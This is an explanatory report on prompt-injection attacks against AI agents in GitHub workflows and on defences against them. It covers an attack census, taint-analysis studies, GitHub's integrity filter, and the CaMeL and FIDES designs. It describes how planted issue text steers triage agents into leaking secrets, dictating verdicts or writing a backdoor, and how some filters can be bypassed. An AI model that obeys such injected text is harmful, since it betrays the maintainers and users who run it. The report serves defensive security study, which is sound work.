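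That left 43 attacks. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for some other job, and eight to dictate its verdict. One of those eight targeted a triage agent that was supposed to screen bug reports for a Microsoft project. A report contained a note saying that someone had already reviewed it and telling the agent to let it through.

More than half of the attacks addressed a particular triage, review or pipeline agent. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which suggests the attackers had read the project's workflow files. Some of the attackers may have been researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack has worked. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services could receive real secrets.

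The census does not show how many attempts succeeded, so Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five current models with simulated tools. Four never followed the hidden instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, followed them in eight attacks, seven of which targeted triage agents. This is concerning because small, cheap models are a natural choice for triage, which runs on every new issue. Each model gave only one response per attack, under prompts that approximated the real projects' set-ups, so these figures are not success rates for live pipelines.

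On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attempts were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read the hidden text.

### Why safe quoting is no longer enough

Aikido's demonstration succeeded even though Google's triage workflow followed the standard advice against script injection by passing each issue's title and body as variables. This kept the shell from running the text, but the model still received it intact.

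Quoting protects a shell because the shell can handle an issue's title without interpreting it. But a triage agent's job is to interpret the title, so any quoting that removed the title's meaning would also stop the agent from doing its job. Filters that look for commands or unusual characters don't solve this either, because a malicious request can be written in plain English, as GitLost's was.

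Outsiders no longer have to supply working code either. One attack in Nakibly and Babo's census targeted a small game bot that turned users' feature requests into GitHub issues for a coding agent to implement. A user's request for a new command also asked for a secret function that would award that user a million points. The agent would have had to design and write this backdoor itself. The user needed only to influence an agent that had the authority to change the code. Security researchers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy.

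Maintainers still need to quote an agent's answer safely wherever it goes into a script, a path that Wang and colleagues call prompt-to-script. Quoting keeps the script from running the answer as a command. It does not help if the answer is a valid label that an outsider's text led the agent to choose.

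## How many pipelines let outsiders' text steer an agent?

The attacks on Cline, Gemini CLI and other projects show that outsiders can reach an agent, but they don't show how many pipelines are exposed. The fullest count comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran their analysis tool, TaintAWI, on 13,392 public workflows that use AI actions. In May 2026 they reported that an outsider could exploit 496 of these, or 3.7 percent.

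In 393 of those 496, the outsider's text reaches a model that only returns text, and the danger comes from a script that uses the model's answer. The other 103 involve an agent in the strict sense, with tools of its own.

### Following text through a workflow

Static taint analysis looks for security holes by reading a program without running it. An analyst first lists the places where untrusted data can enter, called sources, and the operations where it could do harm, called sinks. The tool marks data from each source as tainted and then propagates the mark to whatever the program derives from that data, such as a longer string that contains it or a file that stores it. If the mark reaches a sink and no check along the way makes the path safe, the tool raises an alert. This is fast, and TaintAWI needed about 12 minutes for the whole collection. The drawback is that the tool may follow paths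 that never occur in a real run. (Tracking taint while an agent runs is a different technique, used as a defence.)

In *ARGUS*, Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues built the first such tool for GitHub workflows and searched about 2.8 million of them for places where outside text could run as code. A language model makes this kind of tracking harder. In ordinary code, an analyst can usually see whether an output contains part of an input, but a label that a model picks may share no words with the issue that determined it. Wang and colleagues treat everything the model returns as tainted if any part of the prompt is tainted.

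The method has five rules. In them, A is an AI action, Prompt(A) is the set of inputs it reads as instructions, Output(A) is the set of results it passes on, and u ⇝ v means data can flow from u to v.

1. Source: if u ∈ Sources, then u is tainted.
2. Flow: if u is tainted and u ⇝ v, then v is tainted.
3. Prompt-to-agent: if u is tainted, u ∈ Prompt(A) and A is an agent, raise an alert.
4. Output: if u is tainted, u ∈ Prompt(A) and v ∈ Output(A), then v is tainted.
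5. Prompt-to-script: if v is tainted, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w and w ∈ Sinks, raise an alert.

The sources are fields an outsider can fill in, including titles, descriptions, comments, branch names and commit messages. The sinks in rule 5 are later operations that change something, such as a command that edits an issue or pushes code.

TaintAWI then discards any path an outsider could not start, for example because the action admits only people with write access or because the workflow checks the author's status. A line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions does not count as a guard, since the same model reads the warning and the attack.

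### The issue labeller, rule by rule

OpenAI's labelling workflow for its Codex repository contains both patterns. Rule 1 taints the title and body of a stranger's issue. The workflow inserts them into the prompt, so rule 2 taints the prompt. Codex is an agent, so rule 3 raises a prompt-to-agent alert.

The second path begins with the agent's answer, which rule 4 marks as tainted. Rule 2 carries the taint into the separate job that applies the labels, and rule 5 raises a prompt-to-script alert at the command that changes the labels. Neither path has a guard, because the workflow lets any GitHub user start the agent. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

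Attackers had already targeted the Codex labeller twice, on April 3 and 4, 2026. Both attacks, among the 43 in Nakibly and Babo's census, tried to steal the workflow's secrets.

The two patterns need different fixes. Removing the agent's tools would address the first, but the script would still use the agent's answer unchecked. Checking the answer would help with the second, provided the check covers everything the script uses. Google's official example of a Gemini triage workflow checked the labels the model chose but not the issue number that came with them, so a malicious issue could have changed the labels on another issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted this example or a close variant. Google has since corrected the example.

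### What the study counted

Wang and colleagues started from GitHub's marketplace category for AI-assisted actions, added a few from their own searches, and were able to analyse 1,033. They classified the actions with a language model and checked a sample of 100 by hand. The model's entries matched theirs 95.9 percent of the time. Only 160 of the actions were agents. Another 572 called a model without giving it an agent's tools, and the remaining 301 did not use a language model. Of the 1,033 actions, 21 had a way to check who was calling.

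TaintAWI found a path from an outsider's text to a sink in 881 of the 13,392 workflows. A guard blocked the path in 362 of these, leaving 519 alerts. The researchers reviewed every alert by hand and rejected 23. The 496 confirmed alerts came from 440 repositories.

Issue titles or bodies were a source in 86.5 percent of the confirmed cases. Nakibly and Babo similarly found that attackers placed 39 of their 43 attacks in issues. A later script was involved in 84.5 percent of the confirmed cases and the agent itself in 20.8 percent; 26 workflows involved both. In 391 cases the outsider could influence a change on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, and in 307 the path led to a shell or another tool.

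Of the 362 guarded workflows, 335 relied at least partly on a check built into the action, while only 56 had an effective check that the maintainers had written into the workflow. A project's exposure therefore depended heavily on which action it used, as the study's counts for five common actions show.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed exploitable | Share | Built-in caller check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
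| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* also found that, among the actions it reviewed, only claude-code-action and codex-action require the caller to have write access by default. This check probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since projects also use these actions for different jobs. TaintAWI assumes that a strict setting works as documented, and RyotaK's bypass of the Claude Code check showed that it may not.

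Copies of an old GitHub starter workflow produced 93 of the 519 alerts. The workflow uses a model to summarise each new issue, and the old version pasted the model's summary directly into a shell script, which allowed script injection through the model. GitHub fixed the workflow in late February 2026, but projects that had already copied it kept the old version.

### Why other tools missed most of these cases

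Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows. Two were pattern-matching scanners for prompt injection. The other two, ARGUS and GitHub's CodeQL, were general taint analysers, and the researchers told them which inputs were prompts. Each tool raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts, but none covered more than 78 of the 496 confirmed cases.

All four detect when an issue's text enters a prompt, but they do not trace the model's answer into the script that uses it. In 393 of the confirmed cases, that script was the only sink. TaintAWI has the same limitation without rule 4, and its coverage fell from 496 cases to 103 when the researchers switched that rule off.

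The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own alerts, so it could not miss any of them. There is no complete list of vulnerable workflows to test against. To look for missed cases, the researchers sampled 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised and found 13 real vulnerabilities. The rate is low, but the other tools raised thousands of such alerts, so TaintAWI may have missed a hundred or more cases, depending on how much those alerts overlap.

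### How much weight the 3.7 percent can bear

The researchers called a workflow "exploitable" if they read it and judged that an outsider could influence it. They did not attack the live projects. Isbarov and colleagues test attacks in live pipelines because success also depends on the sandbox, the network rules, where credentials are stored and what the token may do. Attacks on some of the 496 would probably fail under those conditions, or achieve little more than a wrong label.

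Some of the workflows may not be in use. Of the 496 cases, 343 had not been reported before. The researchers prioritized the 187 of these whose repositories had at least one star or one successful workflow run, which suggests that the other 156 had neither. By the time of publication, maintainers had responded in 26 cases and had accepted or fixed 24.

The figure also depends heavily on the ai-inference action, which accounts for 79.2 percent of the confirmed cases. Without it, the rate falls from 3.7 percent to about 0.8 percent. The lower rate is this study's better estimate of how often an outsider can steer an agent that has tools. The study covers only public repositories, not companies' private pipelines.

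In other respects the count is too low, because TaintAWI covers only runs that an outsider can start. It leaves out runs in which a maintainer asks an agent to deal with a stranger's issue. Fendley and colleagues included such runs and counted 4,174 hijackable workflows among 112,568, but their definition is too different for a direct comparison.

The rules also start from text that the triggering event supplies, so they can miss text that the agent fetches during the run. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it retrieve the text through a restricted command. This keeps the issue's text out of the maintainers' prompt, but the agent still reads it. TaintAWI could therefore stop flagging a workflow rewritten this way, even though a persuasive issue could still steer the agent.

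### What later measurements change

In October 2026, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues copied almost 197,000 active repositories for *GHAgentCI* (2026) and found 9,265 current workflows that use coding agents. More reassuringly, 85 percent of those that start from an issue or comment restrict who can trigger them.

Much of the gap between that result and TaintAWI's lower figure, 41 percent of paths with guards, comes from what each study counted. Ogenrwot and colleagues analysed only twelve named agents, which probably exclude ai-inference. Without the 393 exploitable ai-inference workflows, guards blocked about three quarters of TaintAWI's remaining paths. The two sets of results then roughly match, and in both, most projects running a real coding agent limit who can start it.

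Other precautions are less common. Of the same issue and comment workflows, 19 percent explicitly declare their token's permissions. Of the 327 workflows that use pull_request_target, the trigger that exposed TanStack, 55 percent restrict who can start them. These figures come from automated analysis of the workflow files, which Ogenrwot and colleagues describe as exploratory.

They also found that dedicated actions such as claude-code-action fell from 73.9 percent of new agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the others run an agent's command-line program directly or use GitHub Agentic Workflows. Wang and colleagues found their workflows by searching for the names of actions, so repeating their search now would miss a growing share. Any such count also goes out of date quickly, because an estimated 44 percent of repositories that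 adopt an agent workflow have none left a year later.

GitHub Agentic Workflows have spread especially fast. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 25,014 of them in 5,051 repositories. Few of these workflows warn the agent about malicious text. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) found that 9.4 percent of 288 sampled instruction texts explicitly addressed prompt injection. TaintAWI would not count such a warning as a guard.

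Among the agentic workflows with surviving logs, 79 percent had run on a schedule and 5 percent in response to an issue. An outsider cannot start a scheduled run, but the agent may still read what outsiders have written since the last one. One weekly workflow in a Microsoft Azure repository reads the feedback on merged pull requests and proposes changes to the instructions the project gives its coding agent. Checking who started the run would not show who wrote that feedback. In August 2026, the workflow went through 49 pull requests, and a maintainer revised its proposals before merging them.

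## How can a pipeline withhold untrusted content from an agent?

To protect an agent that runs on a schedule, a pipeline has to check who wrote each text the agent would read. A read gate makes this check outside the model and removes anything below a chosen integrity level before the agent receives it. A malicious comment that the gate removes cannot influence the agent, however persuasive it is.

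The most developed read gate in use is integrity filtering, a feature of GitHub Agentic Workflows. It took its present form on March 19, 2026, when GitHub replaced an older on-off setting called lockdown with a choice of levels, according to the company's *Weekly Update* (2026). In June, GitHub (2026) opened Agentic Workflows to public preview and listed the filter among its safeguards.

An agent in this product reads issues, comments and pull requests by calling tools through a gateway that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the agent asks for all open issues, for example, the gateway gets the list from GitHub, works out each issue's integrity level and removes issues below the workflow's threshold before passing the list to the agent. The gateway also logs each removal with the author's name and the reason, which helps maintainers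 notice when the threshold excludes something the agent needs.

### The five levels

An item's starting level depends on the author's relationship to the repository, whether a maintainer has merged the item, and whether the repository is private.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a branch of the repository itself; everything in a private repository; content from recognised bots such as Dependabot |
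| Unapproved | Content from past contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Content from everyone else, including people with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Content from accounts the maintainers have blocked |

Pull requests from the repository's own branches rank as approved because only someone with write access can create such a branch. A "first-time contributor" is someone proposing their first change to the repository. Someone who only reports a bug usually has no recorded relationship with the project, so the report ranks as "none".

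Maintainers choose one of the top four levels as the threshold, and the agent receives items at that level or above. No threshold admits blocked content. If maintainers don't set a threshold, GitHub uses "approved" in public repositories and no filter in private or internal ones. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, still listed the same four thresholds and public default in July 2026.

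### Computing an item's level

Maintainers can adjust the starting level with four lists: blocked users, refusal labels, trusted users and approval labels. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires the gateway to apply these in a fixed order. If b is the starting level, the first matching rule gives the final level L:

1. L = blocked, if the author is a blocked user.
2. L = none, if the item has a refusal label.
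3. L = max(b, approved), if the author is a trusted user.
4. L = max(b, approved), if the item has an approval label.
5. L = b in all other cases.

The agent receives the item only if L ≥ m, where m is the threshold. Because rules 3 and 4 take the maximum, a merged item stays at "merged". An organisation can also maintain the four lists centrally, and the gateway then adds the central entries to those in each workflow.

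The table applies these rules to seven items in a public repository. The last four columns show whether an agent would receive the item at each threshold.

| Item | Starting level | Final level | Merged | Approved | Unapproved | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's issue | None | None | No | No | No | Yes |
| A collaborator's comment | Approved | Approved | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider's merged pull request | Merged | Merged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
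| A past contributor's comment | Unapproved | Unapproved | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider's issue with an approval label | None | Approved | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trusted contractor's issue with both an approval and a refusal label | Unapproved | None | No | No | No | Yes |
| A blocked user's issue with an approval label | None | Blocked | No | No | No | No |

The agent would receive one of the seven items at "merged", three at "approved", four at "unapproved" and six at "none".

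The refusal label lowers the contractor's issue to "none" because it takes effect before the contractor's trusted status and the approval label, either of which would have raised the issue to "approved". A maintainer may wrongly assume that labeling an issue as needing a security review hides it from every agent, but an agent with the lowest threshold still receives it. To hide it from all agents, the maintainer would have to block the author, which also hides everything else that person writes.

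### How a maintainer endorses an item

Merging is the strongest endorsement, because a maintainer has accepted the change and the resulting commit cannot be altered afterwards. However, GitHub gives the same top rank to the merged pull request itself, including the description the outsider wrote. A reviewer who studied the code may have only skimmed that description.

An approval label endorses an issue or pull request without accepting any code. GitHub does not let people label individual comments, but since version 0.68.2 maintainers can turn on endorsement by emoji reaction. By default, a thumbs-up or heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". GitHub Next explains that disapproval overrides approval when trusted people disagree.

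These endorsements are quick, so they are practical but fairly weak evidence of careful review. A maintainer who approves an issue from its normal page may also endorse a hidden HTML comment. The published rules check only whether the label is present, not whether the text has changed since a maintainer added it. RyotaK's attack on the Claude Code action relied on this kind of late edit. A safer endorsement would apply to one version of the text and lapse when someone changed it.

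### The theory behind the filter

In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed a way to protect the integrity of data in secure computer systems. In his strict policy, a program may read data only if the data's integrity level is at least as high as its own. This rule forbids "reading down". A companion rule forbids "writing up", so a program may write only to places whose level is no higher than its own. If i(s) is the program's level and i(o) is the level of the data, the rules are:

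- Read only if i(o) ≥ i(s).
- Write only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

An honest program can produce bad results from bad data, so nobody should trust its output more than the least trustworthy data it has read. This applies even more strongly to an agent, because what it reads can change what it tries to do. The threshold in GitHub's filter acts as the agent's own trust level.

GitHub Next built the filter on a more general model called decentralized information flow control (DIFC). DIFC replaces the single ranking with sets of tags. Every agent and every resource has a secrecy set, which records where its data came from, and an integrity set, which records how far others can trust it. If the agent has the sets S_A and I_A, and the resource has S_R and I_R, the rules are:

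- Read only if S_R ⊆ S_A and I_A ⊆ I_R.
- Write only if S_A ⊆ S_R and I_R ⊆ I_A.

The symbol ⊆ means the second set contains everything in the first. The integrity half of the read rule therefore requires the resource to have every integrity tag the agent demands. GitHub's levels fit this scheme if each level keeps the tags of the levels below it. An agent with the threshold "approved" would demand {none, unapproved, approved}. A past contributor's comment would have only {none, unapproved}, so the gateway would remove it. A merged commit would have all four tags, so the gateway would let it through.

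The secrecy half prevents leaks. An agent that can read a private repository has that repository's tag in S_A. A public comment thread does not have the tag, so the write rule would stop the agent from posting there. This could have prevented the GitLost leak, but GitHub Next said the product tracked secrecy labels without yet enforcing them. That may be changing, since GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a September release that automatically generates integrity and confidentiality policies for workflows that log in as a GitHub App.

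The integrity half of the write rule also had little practical effect in the version of the gateway documented on pkg.go.dev in March 2026. The gateway gave output channels an empty integrity set. Every set contains the empty set, so an agent passed this test whether it had read strangers' text or only merged code. GitHub instead limits what an agent can write by staging its changes for a separate job to check.

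### Labelling and deciding

GitHub splits the filter into a guard, which tags each item, and a reference monitor, which compares the tags. Only the guard contains knowledge about GitHub. To assign tags, it examines the tool call and the response, and it can make read-only requests for missing facts, such as an issue's author. It does not decide whether the agent may read an item.

The monitor makes that decision by comparing sets. It treats a tag such as "approved:myorg/web-app" as a string and has no rules about collaborators or merges. Developers can therefore support another data source, such as the issue tracker Jira, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor. This also keeps the monitor small and easier to check for mistakes. But if a guard gives a stranger's comment the wrong tags, the monitor cannot correct them.

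A tool without its own guard gets a default one, which assigns empty sets of tags. Once GitHub's guard has given the agent a minimum level, the read rule blocks data from such a tool because an empty set lacks the tags the agent requires. This happens even though the package documentation describes the default as allowing everything. The same documentation explains that calls to an unguarded output channel would fail for this reason, and that GitHub wrote a special guard to let them through. In a workflow with a minimum level, an unlabelled source therefore seems more likely to stop working than to expose the agent to unvetted text.

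### What reaches the agent without passing the filter

The gateway filters what the agent fetches from GitHub, but the text of the event that started the run reaches the agent by a different route. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a check on the role of the person who triggered the run, followed by a sanitizer that prepares the text for the prompt. The sanitizer disables mentions of other users, converts HTML tags to plain text, removes links to untrusted sites and cuts off very long posts. None of these steps depends on who wrote the text.

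GitHub's *Templating* described the same route in September 2026 and did not mention integrity levels. So if a workflow pastes an issue's text into the prompt, the agent probably reads that text whatever the threshold is. The technical reference places the filter at the gateway, which acts only on tool calls, although GitHub's maintenance guide claims that filtering happens before the run starts.

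The role check offers some protection because, by default, it let only people with write access trigger a workflow as of January 2026, according to a copy of the instructions in Z3Prover's *GitHub Agentic Workflows* (2026). The trigger rules that GitHub (2026) began previewing in June can tighten this check. But both measures check the person who caused the event. If a workflow starts when a maintainer assigns a stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check and the stranger's words enter the prompt.

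Maintainers can avoid this by putting only the issue's number in the prompt, as Wang and colleagues recommended. When the agent fetches the issue, the gateway checks the author first and withholds the issue if it ranks too low.

As far as the published design shows, the gateway also cannot filter files on the runner's disk, because an agent can open a checked-out file without calling a GitHub tool. This matters little if the workflow has checked out the default branch, where everything already ranks as merged. But if it has checked out an outsider's pull request, the agent can read unmerged code and instruction files, whatever the threshold.

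Workflow authors can also import text directly into the prompt. GitHub restricts imported files to the repository's .github folder, but it allows imports from any web address. It strips HTML comments and rejects some kinds of template code, but it doesn't check who wrote the page, so whoever controls the page can write part of the agent's instructions.

GitHub uses a firewall with a list of permitted domains for pages that the agent looks up itself. The list filters by site rather than by author, and many useful sites publish strangers' comments. If the list included github.com, an agent might be able to open a filtered issue as an ordinary web page. However, GitHub reported in September that the firewall had blocked requests to github.com from one of GitHub's own agents.

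Setup steps, which prepare material before the agent starts, are partly protected. When maintainers set a threshold, GitHub adds a proxy that filters calls from its command-line program, gh. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026) explains that the proxy recognises about 25 web request patterns and queries to GitHub's other interface, GraphQL. The proxy applies the threshold and the list of allowed repositories, but not the four lists of users and labels. In the table of seven items, a setup step with the threshold "none" could therefore fetch the blocked user's issue and save it to a file for the agent to read. At "approved", the same step could not fetch the outsider's issue that a maintainer had endorsed.

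GitHub adds this proxy when a workflow sets a threshold explicitly. A public repository that relies on the automatic default may therefore filter content for its agent but not for its setup steps. Setting the threshold in the workflow file avoids that uncertainty.

Notes that an agent keeps between runs could also carry untrusted text from a permissive run to a strict one. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* addresses this by storing the agent's memory in a separate branch for each integrity level. TanStack's shared cache had no similar separation.

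### The triage problem

A strict gate suits an agent that doesn't need to read text from strangers, such as one that tidies merged code. But a triage agent has to read bug reports, and many of those come from people the gate would exclude. In a public repository with the default threshold, a triage agent could not fetch an ordinary user's issue until a maintainer had endorsed it.

GitHub ran into this problem in the repository where it develops the product. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report — 2026-03-19* (2026) counted 1,543 filtered events in 52 workflow runs over seven days. Almost three quarters came from agents requesting lists of issues. All but 70 of the events occurred on March 19. GitHub attributed the spike to a large number of new issues that day, but it also released the new integrity levels then, which may have contributed.

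The problem continued after the launch. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report — 2026-04-01* (2026) describes triage agents that repeatedly tried to process issues from the community, failed to get them and tried again on the next scheduled run. Two issues appeared in nearly every run of two of the workflows. Filtered events rose from 174 on March 31 to 265 the next day. Only 22 percent involved content tagged "unapproved", so most of what the agents missed seems to have come from people with no standing in the project. Each removal counts as a separate event, so a few issues that are filtered repeatedly can produce a large total.

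This may have been the right outcome for Issue Monster, one of the affected workflows. It selects issues and assigns them to a coding agent, and a maintainer might well want to vet a stranger's request before the agent starts writing code. But in a workflow that only sorts new issues, the filter prevented the agent from doing its job.

GitHub's advice on triage is inconsistent. Its reference recommends the threshold "unapproved" for community triage, but an earlier copy from May also suggested "none" for triage bots. The July guide sets its example triage agent, Repo Assist, to "unapproved" and says the agent sees all incoming content, including posts from untrusted users. According to the guide's own table, however, "unapproved" excludes people with no prior relationship to the project. An agent that must read every report needs "none".

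GitHub matches the setting more closely to the task for its own agents. Its moderation agent, which looks for spam, runs at "none". GitHub reviewed that agent's logs, found that the guard was running without filtering anything, and concluded that this appeared intentional. An agent that reviews pull requests for needless complexity runs at "approved", even though it can only comment and cannot block a merge.

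Maintainers could keep a strict threshold and endorse outsiders' issues one at a time. This works for a project with a few reports a week. In a busy project, a maintainer who reads every issue carefully enough to endorse it has already done much of the triage.

The July guide proposes dividing the work instead. A triage agent with a low threshold sorts incoming issues, and agents that change code use a higher threshold. The triage agent can do only what its workflow file declares, such as adding labels or comments. This limits the immediate damage from a malicious issue, but the triage agent's output can still weaken the stricter agents' gate, for instance if it is allowed to apply approval labels.

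Untrusted content can also reach an agent through another agent's comments. GitHub ranks content from its github-actions bot as approved, and workflows normally post under that bot's name. A triage agent could summarise a stranger's issue in a comment, and an agent with stricter input rules could then read the summary as approved text, even though the gateway would have withheld the issue itself. Biba's rule against writing up would prevent this, because an agent that had read low-integrity text could not produce high-integrity text. To get the same protection, GitHub would have to rank the bot's comment by what the agent had read before writing it.

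## Can an agent read untrusted content and still be limited in what it does next?

A triage agent has to read strangers' bug reports, so a read gate strict enough to protect it would also stop it from doing its job. The pipeline can instead let the agent read a report and then withdraw any authority whose use the report's author shouldn't be able to influence. The pipeline still has to record who wrote each input, but it uses that record to limit what the agent may do next.

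### The low-water-mark rule

Biba's strict policy bars a program from reading less trusted data. He also described a looser policy, in which the program may read that data but its trust level then drops to match. The level can fall but never rise, which is why the policy is called "low-water mark". LOMAC, a research system from 2000, brought the idea to ordinary operating systems. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies it to AI agents. A subagent can keep its tools after reading untrusted data because the policy restricts its later calls.

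An agent's context is everything its model has in front of it, including the operator's prompt, files and tool results. If i(x) is the integrity level of an item x, and r(t) is the level that a tool t requires, the rule has two parts:

- I(context) = the minimum of i(x) over every item x in the context.
- Allow a call to t only if I(context) ≥ r(t).

*APPA* (2026) uses the same minimum and calls each tool's requirement a trust floor. A program outside the model checks that the floor is met before each call, so the limit holds even if a stranger's text has taken over the model.

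Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to investigate a bug in a public repository. The project uses GitHub's levels and requires "approved" for pushing code but only "none" for proposing a label.

| Step | What the agent reads | Item's level | Context's level | Push code? | Propose a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task in the workflow file | Merged | Merged | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Source code on the default branch | Merged | Merged | Yes | Yes |
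| 3 | A collaborator's comment | Approved | Approved | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | An outsider's comment | None | None | No | Yes |
| 5 | Another collaborator's comment | Approved | None | No | Yes |

Once the agent reads the outsider's comment, it loses the right to push code, and the trusted comment that follows does not restore that right. Nobody has to judge whether the outsider's comment is malicious. The outsider's comment can still influence the label, so any label that counts as an endorsement needs a stricter requirement than the others.

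Anything an agent writes also takes the integrity level of its context. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, a summary of a low-integrity email is itself low-integrity. This rule would close the gap that bot-posted summaries leave in GitHub's read gate.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar case using an experimental feature that the company released in May. After the triage agent reads an outsider's issue, it can still classify and summarise the issue but can no longer write files. A similar rule for confidentiality stops the agent from posting a public comment after it has read a private file.

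### Why taint is hard to follow through a language model

In an ordinary program, a taint tracker follows data from one memory location to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) explains why this method works badly for agents. A model paraphrases, so a request in untrusted text may reach a tool call with none of its original wording. Untrusted text can also determine which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call. And an agent may save a note in one session and act on it days later, after the tracker has lost its record of where the note came from.

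The safe response is to treat the model's whole output as tainted, as TaintAWI does when it analyses a workflow file. The low-water-mark rule does the same while the agent runs. However, one untrusted item then restricts the rest of the run, including unrelated steps, a problem known as label creep.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured how security restrictions affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack. An agent with no defence completed 98.8 percent of the banking tasks and 93.3 percent of the Slack tasks. With simple taint tracking and policy checks, those figures fell to 37.5 percent and 20.0 percent.

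Coding agents could run into label creep even sooner. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats README files, AGENTS.md, source files and the output of shell commands as untrusted. If a low-water-mark system used those labels, an agent would lose the right to push as soon as it opened the code it was meant to fix. Ranking merged code above unmerged code avoids this, but it means trusting whatever the maintainers have merged.

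Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on recorded tool calls from an agent under attack. It removed significantly more unnecessary labels than six of seven competing methods, and an integrity policy using its labels blocked all 34 attack calls. But it also dropped the labels of a small share of the attack's real flows, and a single such error could restore the agent's right to push code.

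### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

A context keeps its level as long as no untrusted text enters it. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed keeping untrusted text out by using two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this pattern as the basis of both CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known designs.

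CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the privileged model write its plan as a program. For the issue labeller, the program would fetch the issue, have the quarantined model choose a label, and apply that label. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each sensitive call. The stranger's text can change which label the quarantined model picks, but it can't add a step to the program.

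Writing the plan as code also exposes some of the hidden influence that Cai and colleagues describe. If the program branches on an untrusted value, the interpreter can detect that the value decided which steps ran. SPA applies that value's restrictions to every step inside the branch.

The design suits triage better than repair, because an agent that fixes a reported bug can't plan all its steps before anyone has read the report. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility even on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are simpler than bug repair.

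In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL with three newer models. With Qwen-3.8-27B, CaMeL cut the success rate of the worst group of AgentDojo attacks from 48.0 to 0.32 percent, but the utility score fell from 62.6 to 35.1. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the worst group still succeeded 36.1 percent of the time. Scoring may explain part of that rate, since Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when they only change the agent's wording or when a policy has blocked them. On AgentDyn, another benchmark in the comparison, CaMeL scored zero for utility with two of the models and 3.75 with the third. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so CaMeL's developers might have configured it better.

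FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides untrusted text only when reading it would lower the planner's level:

1. Each tool labels the data it returns, field by field where possible.
2. If a field is less trusted than the planner's context, FIDES stores the field and shows the planner only a variable name. The context keeps its level.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. A policy checks the decision to make the call separately from the call's arguments, so it can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body.
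4. If the planner needs something from the text, an isolated model reads the variable and returns a new one with the same low level.
5. The planner can open a variable, but its context then drops as under the low-water-mark rule.

The planner can also limit the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list. A choice among n labels carries at most log₂ n bits, so a stranger who controls a choice among eight labels controls at most three bits. A policy may treat such an answer as safe enough to act on. Limiting the bits does not limit the harm, however, because a single bit can decide whether to release a new version.

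In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | No defence | Simple tracking with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
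| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers part of what simple tracking loses, except in the travel tasks, where the policy already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. OpenAI's stronger o1 model raised FIDES's travel score to 68 percent. But a better model cannot remove all the losses, because more than 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks require the planner to see data before it can choose the next step.

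The perfect security score also depended partly on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Pipeline operators don't know in advance where attacks will appear. When Li and colleagues ran FIDES on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attacks succeeded more often against FIDES than against the undefended agent for all three models. This test was also set up by a rival, but it suggests that the AgentDojo result may not carry over to a new environment without careful labels and policies.

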